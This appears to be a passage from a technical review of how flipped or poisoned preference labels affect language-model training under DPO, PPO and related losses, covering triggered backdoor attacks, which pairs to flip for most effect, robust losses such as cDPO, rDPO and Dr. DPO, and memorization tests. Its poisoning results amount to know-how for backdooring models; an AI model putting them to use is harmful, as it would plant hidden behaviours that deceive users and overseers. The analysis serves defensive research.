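| Pairs flipped | Epochs | Harmfulness, random | Harmfulness, selected | Reward drop, random | Reward drop, selected |
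|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 1.99 | 2.09 | −0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2 | 1.98 | 2.50 | −0.04 | 1.32 |
| 1% | 5 | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 2 | 2.45 | 4.18 | 0.41 | 5.42 |
| 4% | 5 | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.12 | 4.93 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that flipping a selected 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, can have the same effect as otherwise flipping 4% to 5%. By GPT-4's ratings, this was true of Llama 2 after five epochs. However, the selected flips lowered the reward less than random flips of 4% of the pairs did, and after two epochs they had little effect. On Mistral, they lowered the reward about half as much as the 4% random flips after five epochs.

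The results for 1% are more consistent. After five epochs, flipping a selected 1% of the pairs lowered the reward by 2.95 on Llama 2, 4.57 on Mistral and 5.00 on Gemma. Flipping a random 4% lowered it by 3.02, 3.01 and 5.25, respectively. Selection made each flip roughly four times as effective in these runs, and perhaps more on Mistral.

The pairs that Pathmanathan and colleagues call influential are influential only when flipped. Removing a correctly labelled pair with a high margin would probably change little. A flip has the same weight at any margin, so the advantage of the selected pairs must come from their directions $g$. The two responses in a selected pair probably differ clearly in harmfulness. Random pairs include some whose responses are similarly harmful and some that annotators had already mislabelled, so random flips partly cancel. If a quarter of the original labels were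 wrong, for example, a quarter of random flips would correct an error, and the net push would be half as large as if every flip had created an error.

Selecting pairs whose gradients pointed most strongly along the dataset's average gradient worked better than random selection but worse than selecting by margin. The gradients came from a model already trained on the clean data, so pairs it still ranked wrongly may have dominated the average. Spreading the selected pairs over different topics made no clear difference.

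Which pairs had the highest margins also depended on the model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, far more than the 0.5% expected by chance, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. So an estimate of which labels matter for one model may be of little use for another.

### Beta, training time and flips without a trigger

More epochs and a smaller β both made the flips more effective on Llama 2. The result for β agrees with the exact DPO solution. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β also makes the gradient shift smaller, which could have produced the opposite result in a short run. But Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSprop, which, like AdamW, cancels much of the effect of β on step size. Margins still grow more slowly at a small β, so each pair keeps its weight for longer.

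The flips were far less effective without a trigger. On Mistral, selected flips had to cover 25% of the pairs, over 10,000 labels, to do about as much damage as random flips of 50%, which amount to replacing every label with a coin toss. Random flips with a trigger changed the model more than either of these did.

The exact solutions suggest that the trigger matters so much because a label has the most effect where the rest of the data provide little information. A flip without a trigger contradicts thousands of other pairs that favour harmless answers. No clean pair contains the trigger, so the clean data counteract the triggered flips much less. An accidental labelling error is usually more like a flip without a trigger, so the 0.5% figure is weak evidence of how much ordinary mistakes matter.

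The training loss fits this explanation. In a Mistral model trained with 5% triggered flips, the lowest-loss pairs included about 60% of the flipped pairs and the highest-loss pairs included few of them, so the model had learned most of the flips as a consistent rule.

### Whether DPO is more sensitive than PPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues also conclude that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, because they say an attack on PPO requires corrupting at least 4% of the data. The PPO figure comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which used the same dataset with Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters.

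Rando and Tramèr found that the reward model was easy to change. When they flipped 0.5% of the pairs at random, the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs fell from 73% to about 42%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 27%, so the model ranked the harmful response higher about as often as it had ranked it lower before. Accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. But the policy trained with PPO changed clearly only when at least 5% of the pairs were flipped. Flipping 3% was enough if PPO ran for two epochs instead of one. It was also enough if all the flips concerned a single topic, but then the effect was mostly limited to that topic.

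The 0.5% figure for DPO and the 4% or 5% figure for PPO therefore differ in more than the algorithm. The DPO figure comes from selected pairs and up to five epochs of training, and the PPO figure from random pairs and one epoch of PPO. With random pairs, DPO also needed about 4% to 5%, as Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge. They ran both algorithms themselves with 10% random flips and got similar results. This comparison is fairer, but it could miss a moderate difference because 10% is well above what either method needs.

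The claim that DPO is more fragile thus depends on whether selection helps only under DPO. Rando and Tramèr tested selection by flipping the pairs with the largest reward gaps, and concluded that this had nearly the same effect as random flipping. The table gives the smaller reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs, where lower accuracy means the flips had more effect.

| Pairs flipped | Random | Largest reward gap |
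|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% |

Selection by reward gap did worse than random flipping at 0.5% and clearly better at 3%. From 4% up, the reversal was almost complete, so selection had little left to improve. These results are too mixed to show that selection fails, and they cover only the reward model. For the final policy, Rando and Tramèr report that 3% was enough with a second epoch or a single topic, but they do not report this for selection by reward gap.

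Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages protect it from selected label flips, but an earlier experiment counts against this. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the harmlessness labels in another dataset, without a trigger, to make a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model write longer answers. They trained a reward model on the altered data and then trained the policy with PPO. When they chose pairs with large differences in length, the policy's answers were longer than a clean model's on 73.1% of prompts. When they chose at random among pairs whose longer response had lost, the share was 57.1%. The average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86 with the selected pairs and to 74 with the random ones.

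Selection also worked better at 3%, 10% and 20%, but not at 1%, so at least some selected flips keep their advantage through both stages. Length may be an unusually easy target, because harmlessness labels are only weakly related to length and few other pairs would counteract the change. Testing the conjecture directly would require flipping the same selected pairs and training with both DPO and PPO, which none of these studies does.

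### Corruption at successive training stages

The best evidence that DPO is more sensitive comes from random flips. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, starting with SFT on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which were refusals of harmful requests. They then used the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF for either DPO or reward modelling followed by PPO. They corrupted random examples at one or more stages and counted how often the final model complied with harmful requests that contained the trigger. The DPO results below are for the smallest Qwen model, and SFT percentages are shares of the 4,500 refusals.

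| Corrupted data | Next stage | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, up to 4% | clean DPO | 0% |
| DPO, 1.5% | none | 92.8% |
| DPO, 2% | none | 100% |
| SFT, 0.5%, and DPO, 1% | none | 100% |
| SFT, 2%, and DPO, 0.5% | none | 60.8% |
| Reward model, 5% | PPO | near zero |

In this comparison, attacking DPO needed less than a third as much corrupted preference data as attacking RLHF, and possibly much less. However, the two methods ran with different settings: DPO updated the whole network with β = 0.1, while PPO trained only LoRA weights with a KL coefficient of 0.3. In the exact solution, the same reward error moves the policy's log-odds three times as far at 0.1 as at 0.3. It is also unclear which model the PPO result describes. The paper attributes it to the smallest Qwen model, and the same set of results includes successful combinations, but elsewhere the paper calls that model completely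 resistant to the combined attack.

Corrupting both the SFT data and the reward model's data did change the larger models. In Llama 3 8B, the clean reward model's scores for answers with and without the trigger separated only when Sanderson and colleagues corrupted both datasets. A likely reason is that a model trained to refuse harmful requests rarely produces a compliant answer, so a corrupted reward model has few chances to reward one. Corrupted SFT data makes compliant answers more common, and PPO can then reinforce them.

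Corrupting 5% may have been enough for Rando and Tramèr because their SFT data included the corrupted examples and their models did not train on a separate set of refusals. They say that the attack also works with clean SFT data but give no figures. The 5% result may reflect corruption in both SFT and RLHF, which would make RLHF look more sensitive to its preference labels than it is.

Corrupting 2% of the refusals in the SFT data, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90% of triggered requests before preference training began. DPO or PPO on clean data then reduced compliance to almost nothing, but some influence remained. When Sanderson and colleagues corrupted 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs, compliance reached 100%, higher than with 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone. They treat these as equal budgets, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. If DPO used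 all 42,537 pairs, the combined attack altered about 450 examples and the DPO-only attack about 640.

Studies disagree about how well SFT spreads a corrupted behaviour to new prompts. Rando and Tramèr found that SFT alone did not spread it to unseen prompts and topics, even with 10% of the data corrupted. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) found SFT more sensitive than preference training when the corrupted examples taught models to mention a particular name. For Phi-2, a small model, the rate of mentions rose by 3.6 percentage points with corrupted preference data and by 86.4 with corrupted SFT data. Imitation teaches a specific word very directly, whereas answering any harmful request requires a more general change. Sanderson and colleagues saw compliance with new requests after SFT, but those requests came from the same collection as the training examples.

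Sanderson and colleagues also tested a clean DPO stage between corrupted SFT and corrupted PPO. The clean stage largely suppressed the corrupted behaviour, and PPO did not restore it. Corruption introduced during DPO persisted better through PPO with a corrupted reward model.

### Why the theory favours DPO

These experiments suggest that DPO is at least as sensitive as RLHF, while Nika and colleagues' theorem suggests that DPO becomes harder to redirect as the target moves away from the reference model. The main difference between the experiments and the theorem is probably the penalty that the theorem includes in the loss, which restrains DPO much more than the reward model when β is small. None of the descriptions of the DPO experiments mentions adding such a penalty.

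The theorem also assumes that RLHF reaches its exact optimum. In practice, a short PPO run can leave the policy almost unchanged even when the reward model has reversed its ranking, which makes RLHF more resistant to corrupted pairs in experiments than in the theory.

The attacks also differ. In the theorem, the attacker adds new pairs to reach a complete target policy. In the experiments, researchers flip labels on existing pairs and usually need to change only the answers to triggered prompts. The experimental attack therefore has an easier goal but is limited to the existing pairs. These differences apply to both training methods, so they explain less about the methods' order. With this many differences, the experiments do not refute the theorem, which in turn gives little reason to discount them.

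### IPO, KTO and other direct preference methods

Direct preference methods may also differ from one another. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on corrupted HH-RLHF data with five losses. They then measured how far the trigger lowered the helpfulness and harmlessness of its answers compared with a clean model's. The average drop was 30.0 points under DPO, 22.7 under IPO, and between 27 and 29 under each of SLiC, SimPO (a DPO variant without a reference model) and rDPO (a variant designed for random label errors).

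IPO therefore seems the most resistant, but without the trigger, the IPO model's helpfulness differed from the clean model's by about 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO. If both changes were declines, the trigger lowered helpfulness by a further 8 points under IPO and 25 under DPO. IPO may have spread the effect of the flips over more prompts instead of reducing it.

The choice of base model can matter more than the choice of loss. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues corrupted 3% of the pairs so that the chosen response mentioned a particular name, then trained 22 models with DPO. The average increase in triggered mentions of that name ranged from 0.7 to 82 percentage points across the models.

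Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found a larger gap between loss functions in *LLM Hypnosis*, a study of feedback from ordinary users. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 carried misleading ratings of responses to questions about invented animals. In a multiple-choice test, the share of false claims the model chose rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the corrupted prompts were worded. With DPO on the same data, the figure was 11%, but the paper doesn't make clear whether this is the final share or the increase.

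Hillel and colleagues call the effects of KTO and DPO comparable and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the loss. In the multiple-choice test, however, KTO's effect was several times as large as DPO's. This is surprising because multiple choice measures a relative preference, which is what DPO trains. One possible reason is that the gradients from opening words shared by both responses cancel in DPO, whereas KTO trains on each response separately. Hillel and colleagues adjusted some DPO settings to keep training stable, so the loss may not be the only cause. In open-ended answers, the model trained with DPO produced the false claims 5% of the time, and KTO also had little effect with this amount of data.

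### Whether the number or the share of corrupted examples matters

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data. With 100 misleading examples about financial news among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training. They conclude that the effect depends much more on the number of corrupted examples than on their share of the data. This makes sense when the clean examples concern other subjects, because they provide little information about the false claim.

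Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion. Two epochs of PPO with 3% of the pairs flipped had a weaker effect than one epoch with 5%, even though the policy saw more corrupted prompts. However, their clean pairs also concerned harmful requests and trained the model to refuse them. The share of corrupted data should matter more when clean and corrupted examples push the same behaviour in opposite directions.

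The effect of each additional example can also depend on how many others there are. Fu and colleagues fitted a curve to how often Llama 3 8B mentioned one brand name. On this curve, each additional percentage point of corrupted pairs multiplies the frequency by about 4.2, from 0.06% with no corrupted pairs to 0.25% at 1% and 4.5% at 3%. Corrupting 0.1% of the pairs would raise the frequency only from about 0.06% to 0.07%, which suggests the opposite of their interpretation that even a minimal amount of corrupted data can change a model substantially. Dividing the total effect at 3% by the number of corrupted pairs would therefore greatly overstate the effect of the first one.

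## Random label errors and the losses built to withstand them

Most wrong labels are probably accidents, made when annotators misread an answer or have to choose between two responses of similar quality. In *The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024), three annotators compared 160 pairs of model answers, with "equal" as a third option. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often each verdict won, any two annotators probably agreed about 76% of the time.

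Annotators can disagree about a label without it being wrong, and estimates of the error rate vary. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier estimate that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong. Min and colleagues' inspectors judged 13% of random HH-RLHF pairs mislabelled and 18% tied, so the estimate depends heavily on how one counts ties.

Random errors do less damage than the same number of selected ones because they partly cancel. In the earlier example of 60 votes for A and 40 for B, the exact DPO solution produces A 98.3% of the time. If ten random annotators vote for the wrong response by mistake, on average six of them meant to vote for A and four for B, so A's total falls only to 58 and the solution still produces A 96.2% of the time. If all ten had meant to vote for A, its total would fall to 50 and the solution would produce A half the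 time.

Errors on different pairs also push the parameters in different directions, so they add up more slowly than aligned flips. Random flips do share one direction, opposite to that of the clean labels, but this mostly weakens the clean signal rather than replacing it with another. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* that DPO moved away from the reference model more slowly when they flipped 10% or 30% of the labels.

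### Comparing algorithms on noisy labels

Devanathan and colleagues trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on labels from people and from GPT-4 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the model trained with DPO scored 6.99 on MT-Bench when the labels were clean, 7.08 when half were flipped and 6.98 when three-quarters were flipped. When half the labels are flipped, they carry no information about which response is better, so these scores can't have depended much on the labels. The starting model already scored 6.75, which left little improvement for bad labels to undo, so the experiment isn't good evidence that DPO withstands label errors.

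They also varied the amount of data. IPO scored 6.95 with a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's labels but only 5.13 with all of them, while DPO stayed between 6.76 and 6.99. IPO's drop was mostly due to a badly chosen β. On the human labels, tuning β raised IPO from 5.48 to 7.11, close to tuned DPO's 7.18.

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) later compared DPO and KTO on pairs that were ambiguous instead of flipped. It took UltraFeedback prompts and picked each rejected response at random from three alternatives, so the rejected response was sometimes as good as the chosen one. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that averaged 64.3 across seven benchmark scores rose to 64.8 with DPO and 65.7 with KTO. When the rejected responses were replaced with versions containing deliberate mistakes, DPO reached 69.4 and KTO 70.2. Rao and colleagues conclude that KTO is less sensitive to noise. However, KTO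 led by 0.9 points on the ambiguous pairs and 0.8 on the clear ones, so it seems to have been slightly better overall, not better at handling noise.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) also tested PPO, which uses a reward model. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews using 10,000 pairs, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and rated the reviews with a sentiment classifier. With clean labels, DPO and PPO both scored 0.99. With flipped labels, SLiC scored 0.90, DPO 0.88, IPO 0.82 and PPO 0.78.

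This suggests that random errors harm RLHF more, but the evidence is weak. DPO's score moved between 0.72 and 0.93 over the five reported checkpoints, so a different stopping point could have reversed its ranking relative to PPO. The task is also very simple, since one classifier score captures everything the policy has to learn.

### Label smoothing and its opposite

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) for labels that are wrong with some probability ε. It treats each label as a bet, with probability 1 − ε on the stated order and ε on the reverse:

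$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)=-\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

Under cDPO, the weight on a pair becomes $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$. At an assumed error rate of 10%, a pair whose label the model strongly contradicts, with a margin of −5, has a weight of 0.893, compared with 0.993 under DPO. So cDPO barely reduces the push from a label that is probably wrong. But the weight reaches zero at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which is 2.2 here, and is negative beyond that. Training on one wrong label can therefore raise its margin only to 2.2, whereas under DPO the margin could keep growing.

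Chowdhury and colleagues object that cDPO is biased. The second form of the loss makes the reason easy to see. Let $m$ be the margin in favour of the truly better response. If annotators flip labels at rate ε, the average DPO loss on the noisy labels is

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)=-\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon m.$$

This is the cDPO loss. Random errors already smooth the labels, and cDPO smooths them again. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust DPO (rDPO) instead subtracts the term that the errors add:

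$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}=-\log\sigma(m)-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,m.$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over random flips at rate ε, equals the DPO loss on clean labels. If 80% of annotators prefer A and 10% of votes are flipped at random, A receives 74% of the votes. DPO fits a preference of 74%, cDPO fits 69%, and rDPO recovers the original 80%.

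The drawback is that each label has more influence. The rDPO weight is $\sigma(-m)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$, or 1.118 for the pair with $m=-5$. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, a wrong label gets more weight than under DPO. Correct labels do too, and the method relies on there being more of them. Flipping one label changes the gradient by $0.8\,\beta g$ under cDPO, $\beta g$ under DPO and $1.25\,\beta g$ under rDPO, so by this measure rDPO is the most sensitive of the three to a single label.

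Because of this extra sensitivity, rDPO also needs more data, about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels, by Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds. That is 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate and 25 times at 40%. The bounds hold for a log-linear policy and a known error rate.

rDPO also has a problem with the usual dataset, which has only one label per pair. At ε = 10%, the rDPO weight never falls below 0.125, so the loss on a single pair has no minimum and training keeps increasing the pair's margin indefinitely. In the voting example, the loss has no minimum whenever A receives at least 90% of the votes.

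Both corrections also work for reward models. In the film-review experiment, smoothing the reward model's labels raised PPO's score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the unbiased correction raised it to 0.94. For direct training, rDPO returned to 0.99, but cDPO scored 0.83, slightly below DPO. The researchers flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the error rate, but developers working with real annotators have to guess or tune it.

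### Reweighting by how well the model agrees

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO), from Wu and colleagues, needs no assumed error rate. It treats a label as less reliable if the model finds it unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}}=-\beta'\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}\Big).$$

The parameter β′ is separate from β and controls how strongly the loss discounts unlikely labels, with smaller values discounting them more. The weight on pair $i$ is DPO's weight multiplied by a reliability factor:

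$$\sigma(-m_i)\cdot\frac{\sigma(m_i)^{1/\beta'}}{\frac1n\sum_j\sigma(m_j)^{1/\beta'}}.$$

To compare it with the other losses, suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the rest, so the correctly labeled pairs have a margin of 5 and the mislabeled pairs have a margin of −5. At the recommended β′ = 1, the average in the denominator is 0.895. The table gives the weights before multiplication by β, with ε = 10% for cDPO and rDPO.

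| Margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 1.118 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.279 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.117 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.093 | 0.132 | 0.007 |

Only Dr. DPO gives the contradicted pair almost no weight. The 10% of labels that are wrong make up 94% of the total weight under DPO, but 10% under Dr. DPO. At β′ = 1, Dr. DPO's weight follows the same two-sided curve as KTO's.

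This works only if the model learns the correct rule before it fits the errors. At the start of training, Dr. DPO weights all pairs equally, just as DPO does. If the model memorizes a wrong label, the margin on that pair becomes positive and the reliability factor then gives the pair more weight. Zhu and colleagues find a related limit on their own reweighting scheme. For uniform random errors, they can guarantee that it reduces the bias in the gradient only once the average of $\sigma(-m)$ falls below the error rate. That average starts at 0.5, and early in training the reweighting can remove more clean signal than noise.

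### Tests of the corrected losses

Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs correctly. Zhu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the harmlessness part of that dataset and counted how many of its answers to 100 risky prompts a classifier judged safe. PORT, their own method, is in the last row.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Safe answers, 20% flipped | Safe answers, 40% flipped |
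|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 55.2% | 45% | 38% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 55.3% | 50% | 43% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 57.1% | 51% | 44% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 58.8% | 52% | 48% |
| PORT | – | – | 56% | 53% |

Dr. DPO outperformed rDPO and cDPO in both studies. But its accuracy was already 2.6 points higher than DPO's with no labels flipped, and the lead grew to only 3.6 points with 40% flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already in HH-RLHF, which is plausible, though Dr. DPO could also help for reasons unrelated to errors. They also had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with the dataset's chosen responses, and Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with the original labels to 61.7% with 40% flipped. Extra errors shouldn't improve a model, so small differences in these win rates probably mean little.

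Results for cDPO vary across studies. It beat DPO in Zhu and colleagues' tests, matched it in Wu and colleagues' accuracy test, and scored lower in Devanathan and colleagues' experiments at every flip rate above zero. One possible reason is cDPO's low target margin (only 0.4 at ε = 40%), which keeps the policy near the reference model. Whether that helps depends on how good the reference model already is at the task. Results for IPO also vary. Wu and colleagues found it clearly more accurate than DPO on noisy labels, while Zhu and colleagues found almost no difference.

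Real annotators make more mistakes on close calls, so tests with uniform flips may overstate how well these methods work. Zhu and colleagues also tried noise that flipped labels more often when the two responses had similar true rewards. At the 40% noise level, Dr. DPO's lead over DPO in the percentage of safe answers shrank from 10 points to 6, rDPO's from 6 to 2 and cDPO's from 5 to 2. With only 100 prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 5 points, but the decline makes sense because cDPO and rDPO assume the same error rate for every pair, and Dr. DPO can't detect a wrong label when the model can't distinguish the two responses.

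#### Weighting tokens instead of pairs

PORT (Preference Optimization via Robust Token-level reweighting) starts from the idea that a bad response can contain good passages. At each position $t$, it compares the probabilities that the model gives to the chosen and rejected tokens, expressed as percentiles $F_{w,t}$ and $F_{l,t}$ among all tokens in the batch. It then multiplies that position's contribution to the margin by

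$$w_t=1.5\,\exp\!\big(-0.3\,(F_{l,t}-F_{w,t})\big).$$

The weight is 1.22 if the rejected token is at the 90th percentile and the chosen one at the 20th, and 1.85 if the percentiles are reversed. Like Dr. DPO, PORT gives less weight to labels that contradict the model, but the reduction is much smaller because the weight can only range from 1.11 to 2.02.

Every weight is above 1, so PORT at β = 0.1 acts partly like DPO with a β of about 0.15. Zhu and colleagues ran DPO only at β = 0.1, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from weighting tokens differently. In their tuning, raising the constant from 1.0 to 1.5 improved the validation score more than raising the exponent's coefficient from 0.1 to 0.3, which gives some reason to doubt that all of the gain does. Running DPO at β = 0.15 would help settle this.

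PORT also did well on general instructions. With 30% of labels flipped, its answers beat the SFT model's 67.6% of the time, against 56.8% for DPO and 61.6% for Dr. DPO, with standard deviations of 1 to 2 points over three runs. The safety results are harder to interpret. When one user asks how to push their sister into a river, the PORT model replies with a rambling account of Mother's Day. The classifier counts this as safe, though it isn't a useful refusal.

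#### Random and margin-based flips

TPO (tri-level preference optimization), which Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, designed for preferences that change after training, has three parts. For their tests with flipped labels they switched off the parts that deal with changing prompts and user groups. What remained was

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}}=-\log\sigma(m)+\rho\,\max(m,0),$$

where ρ is the largest share of wrong labels to guard against. For positive margins this is exactly the cDPO loss with ε = ρ, and for negative margins it is the DPO loss. At ρ = 10%, the contradicted pair at −5 keeps its full DPO weight of 0.993, and correct pairs stop at a margin of 2.2.

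Jian and Yang trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to continue short emotional texts, with a reward model deciding which continuation was better. They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels, either at random or starting with the pairs that had the largest reward gaps, and tested the models on clean labels. Every method lost accuracy as the share of flipped labels grew. With random flips, rDPO did best, as expected from its design, and TPO was generally better than DPO and close to Dr. DPO. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps first, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates, but TPO overtook all the others at high rates.

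Jian and Yang suggest that TPO did well because it penalizes large margins. The way it weights examples may be another reason. If enough of the clearest pairs are flipped, the model may learn the wrong rule and contradict the remaining correct labels. Dr. DPO would nearly ignore those labels, whereas TPO would give them full weight. cDPO would behave much like TPO here, but Jian and Yang did not include it. They also chose every method's settings using clean validation labels, which developers may not have. For rDPO, they tried assumed error rates only up to 20%, half the highest flip rate.

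### Rare but correct preferences

A surprising label may be correct. Suppose 100 annotators compare A and B without making mistakes, and some of them prefer B. The table shows the preference for A that each loss would produce if fitted exactly, with ε and ρ at 10% and β′ = 1. If β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write A or B, this is also how often the trained policy would write A.

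| Method | 90 votes for A | 60 votes for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| cDPO | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| TPO | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| rDPO | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |

rDPO treats the ten dissenting votes as the errors it expected and removes them. Dr. DPO goes further. At β′ = 1, minimizing its loss means maximizing $p\,\sigma(m)+(1-p)\,\sigma(-m)$, where $p$ is A's share of the vote. This is a straight line in $\sigma(m)$, so any majority, however small, takes everything. One flipped vote then changes nothing unless it changes which response has the majority. The effect is weaker if training computes the average over small batches, and with a batch of one pair Dr. DPO is the same as DPO. cDPO and TPO have the opposite bias and make the minority look larger than it is.

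Ordinary DPO does little to protect minority preferences either. At β = 0.1, it turns a 90% vote for response A into odds of about 3.5 billion to 1 in favour of A. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also makes the general point that standard RLHF and DPO favour whichever response most of the training population prefers.

The difference matters more when a minority preference applies to particular prompts. Suppose 950 pairs favour formal emails and 50, from people writing to close colleagues, favour informal ones. A model that has learned the general rule might put those 50 pairs at a margin of −5. DPO then gives them most of the total weight, so the model can learn the exception. Dr. DPO gives each of them less than a hundredth of the weight it has under DPO, because the margin doesn't distinguish an exception from a mistake.

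There is little direct evidence on how often robust losses suppress minority opinions. Jian and Yang sorted their texts into six groups, the smallest making up 3% of the training data, and measured accuracy on whichever group each model handled worst. Switching from DPO to Dr. DPO lowered that accuracy from 86.2% to 81.0% on the Llama model but raised it from 77.8% to 81.4% on a smaller Qwen model. The groups differed in their texts, not in people's preferences, so the results show that Dr. DPO can lower accuracy on some groups but not that it suppresses minority opinions.

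Some methods do the reverse to protect groups whose preferences the model fits poorly. The full version of TPO gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss. This helps a minority with consistent preferences, but it would also amplify the errors of a careless group of annotators.

Recording who gave each label would help to separate random errors from real disagreement. If 10% of labels differ from the majority because of random slips, every annotator should dissent about 10% of the time. If one annotator in ten dissents on nearly every question about tone and the others hardly ever do, the dissent probably reflects a real preference. None of these losses uses annotator identity.

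## Tests of whether a trained model reveals its preference examples

Preference pairs can contain private information. A chosen response may quote a user's files, and the choice itself may reveal what an annotator thinks about politics or religion. Researchers therefore test whether someone with access to the trained model can make it repeat an example or can tell which examples it was trained on.

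Both kinds of test also measure influence. If training without a pair would have produced the same model, no test of the model could detect that the pair was used, so a successful test is evidence that the pair changed the model. A failed test is weaker evidence that the pair had no effect, because the pair may have changed the model in a way the test doesn't detect.

### Making a model repeat an example

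A model can write a line of its training data without having memorized it. Any competent coding model closes the bracket after "range(10", for example. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, excludes such cases by using a definition called counterfactual memorization. The study splits an example into a prompt and a target, and counts the example as memorized if a model trained on it completes the prompt with the target but a control model trained on the same data without that example does not. A completion matches the target if the edit distance between them is at most 10% of the longer text's length.

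This applies the leave-one-out idea to a single output. Retraining a control model for every example would take too much compute, so Pappu and colleagues used one control that had seen none of the tested examples. Their figures therefore reflect removing all the tested examples at once, not just one.

The test data were 6,554 short Python programs about cryptography, written by Gemini Ultra. In 3,562 of them, the target was a random line of code. The other programs opened a file, and in about half of these the researchers replaced the file's path with one of 100 invented paths that looked personal, such as a research folder under someone's full name. They marked the invented paths as good and the original paths as bad. Each invented path appeared in about 15 programs.

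| How the examples were used | Model | Code lines memorized | File paths memorized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The two Gemini Nano-1 rows share a base model and a control, so they are good evidence that using a reward model prevents nearly all word-for-word repetition. The policy was trained on the examples' prompts but not on their targets. The reward model learned from single responses marked good or bad rather than from pairs, and the reinforcement learning algorithm was a variant of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. Pappu and colleagues also found very little memorization of reward model data with larger models and on other datasets, including HH-RLHF.

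The IPO rows are harder to compare with the rest because they come from different base models and use a different kind of control. Their control was Gemma before any of this training, whereas the Gemini control had been trained on other Python code. A control without that training misses some lines that a trained coding model could predict without having seen them, so part of the 18% to 19% may reflect coding skill rather than memorization.

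IPO's results also resembled those of fine-tuning for the code lines, but not for the file paths. This may be because IPO aims for a finite gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected responses contained the original paths, IPO could reach that gap mainly by making those paths less likely, without making the invented ones the most likely completion. This would not explain why it memorized so many code lines. Pappu and colleagues conclude that direct preference methods memorize more than RLHF. The code-line results support this for IPO, but the study did not test DPO.

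### Influence without repetition

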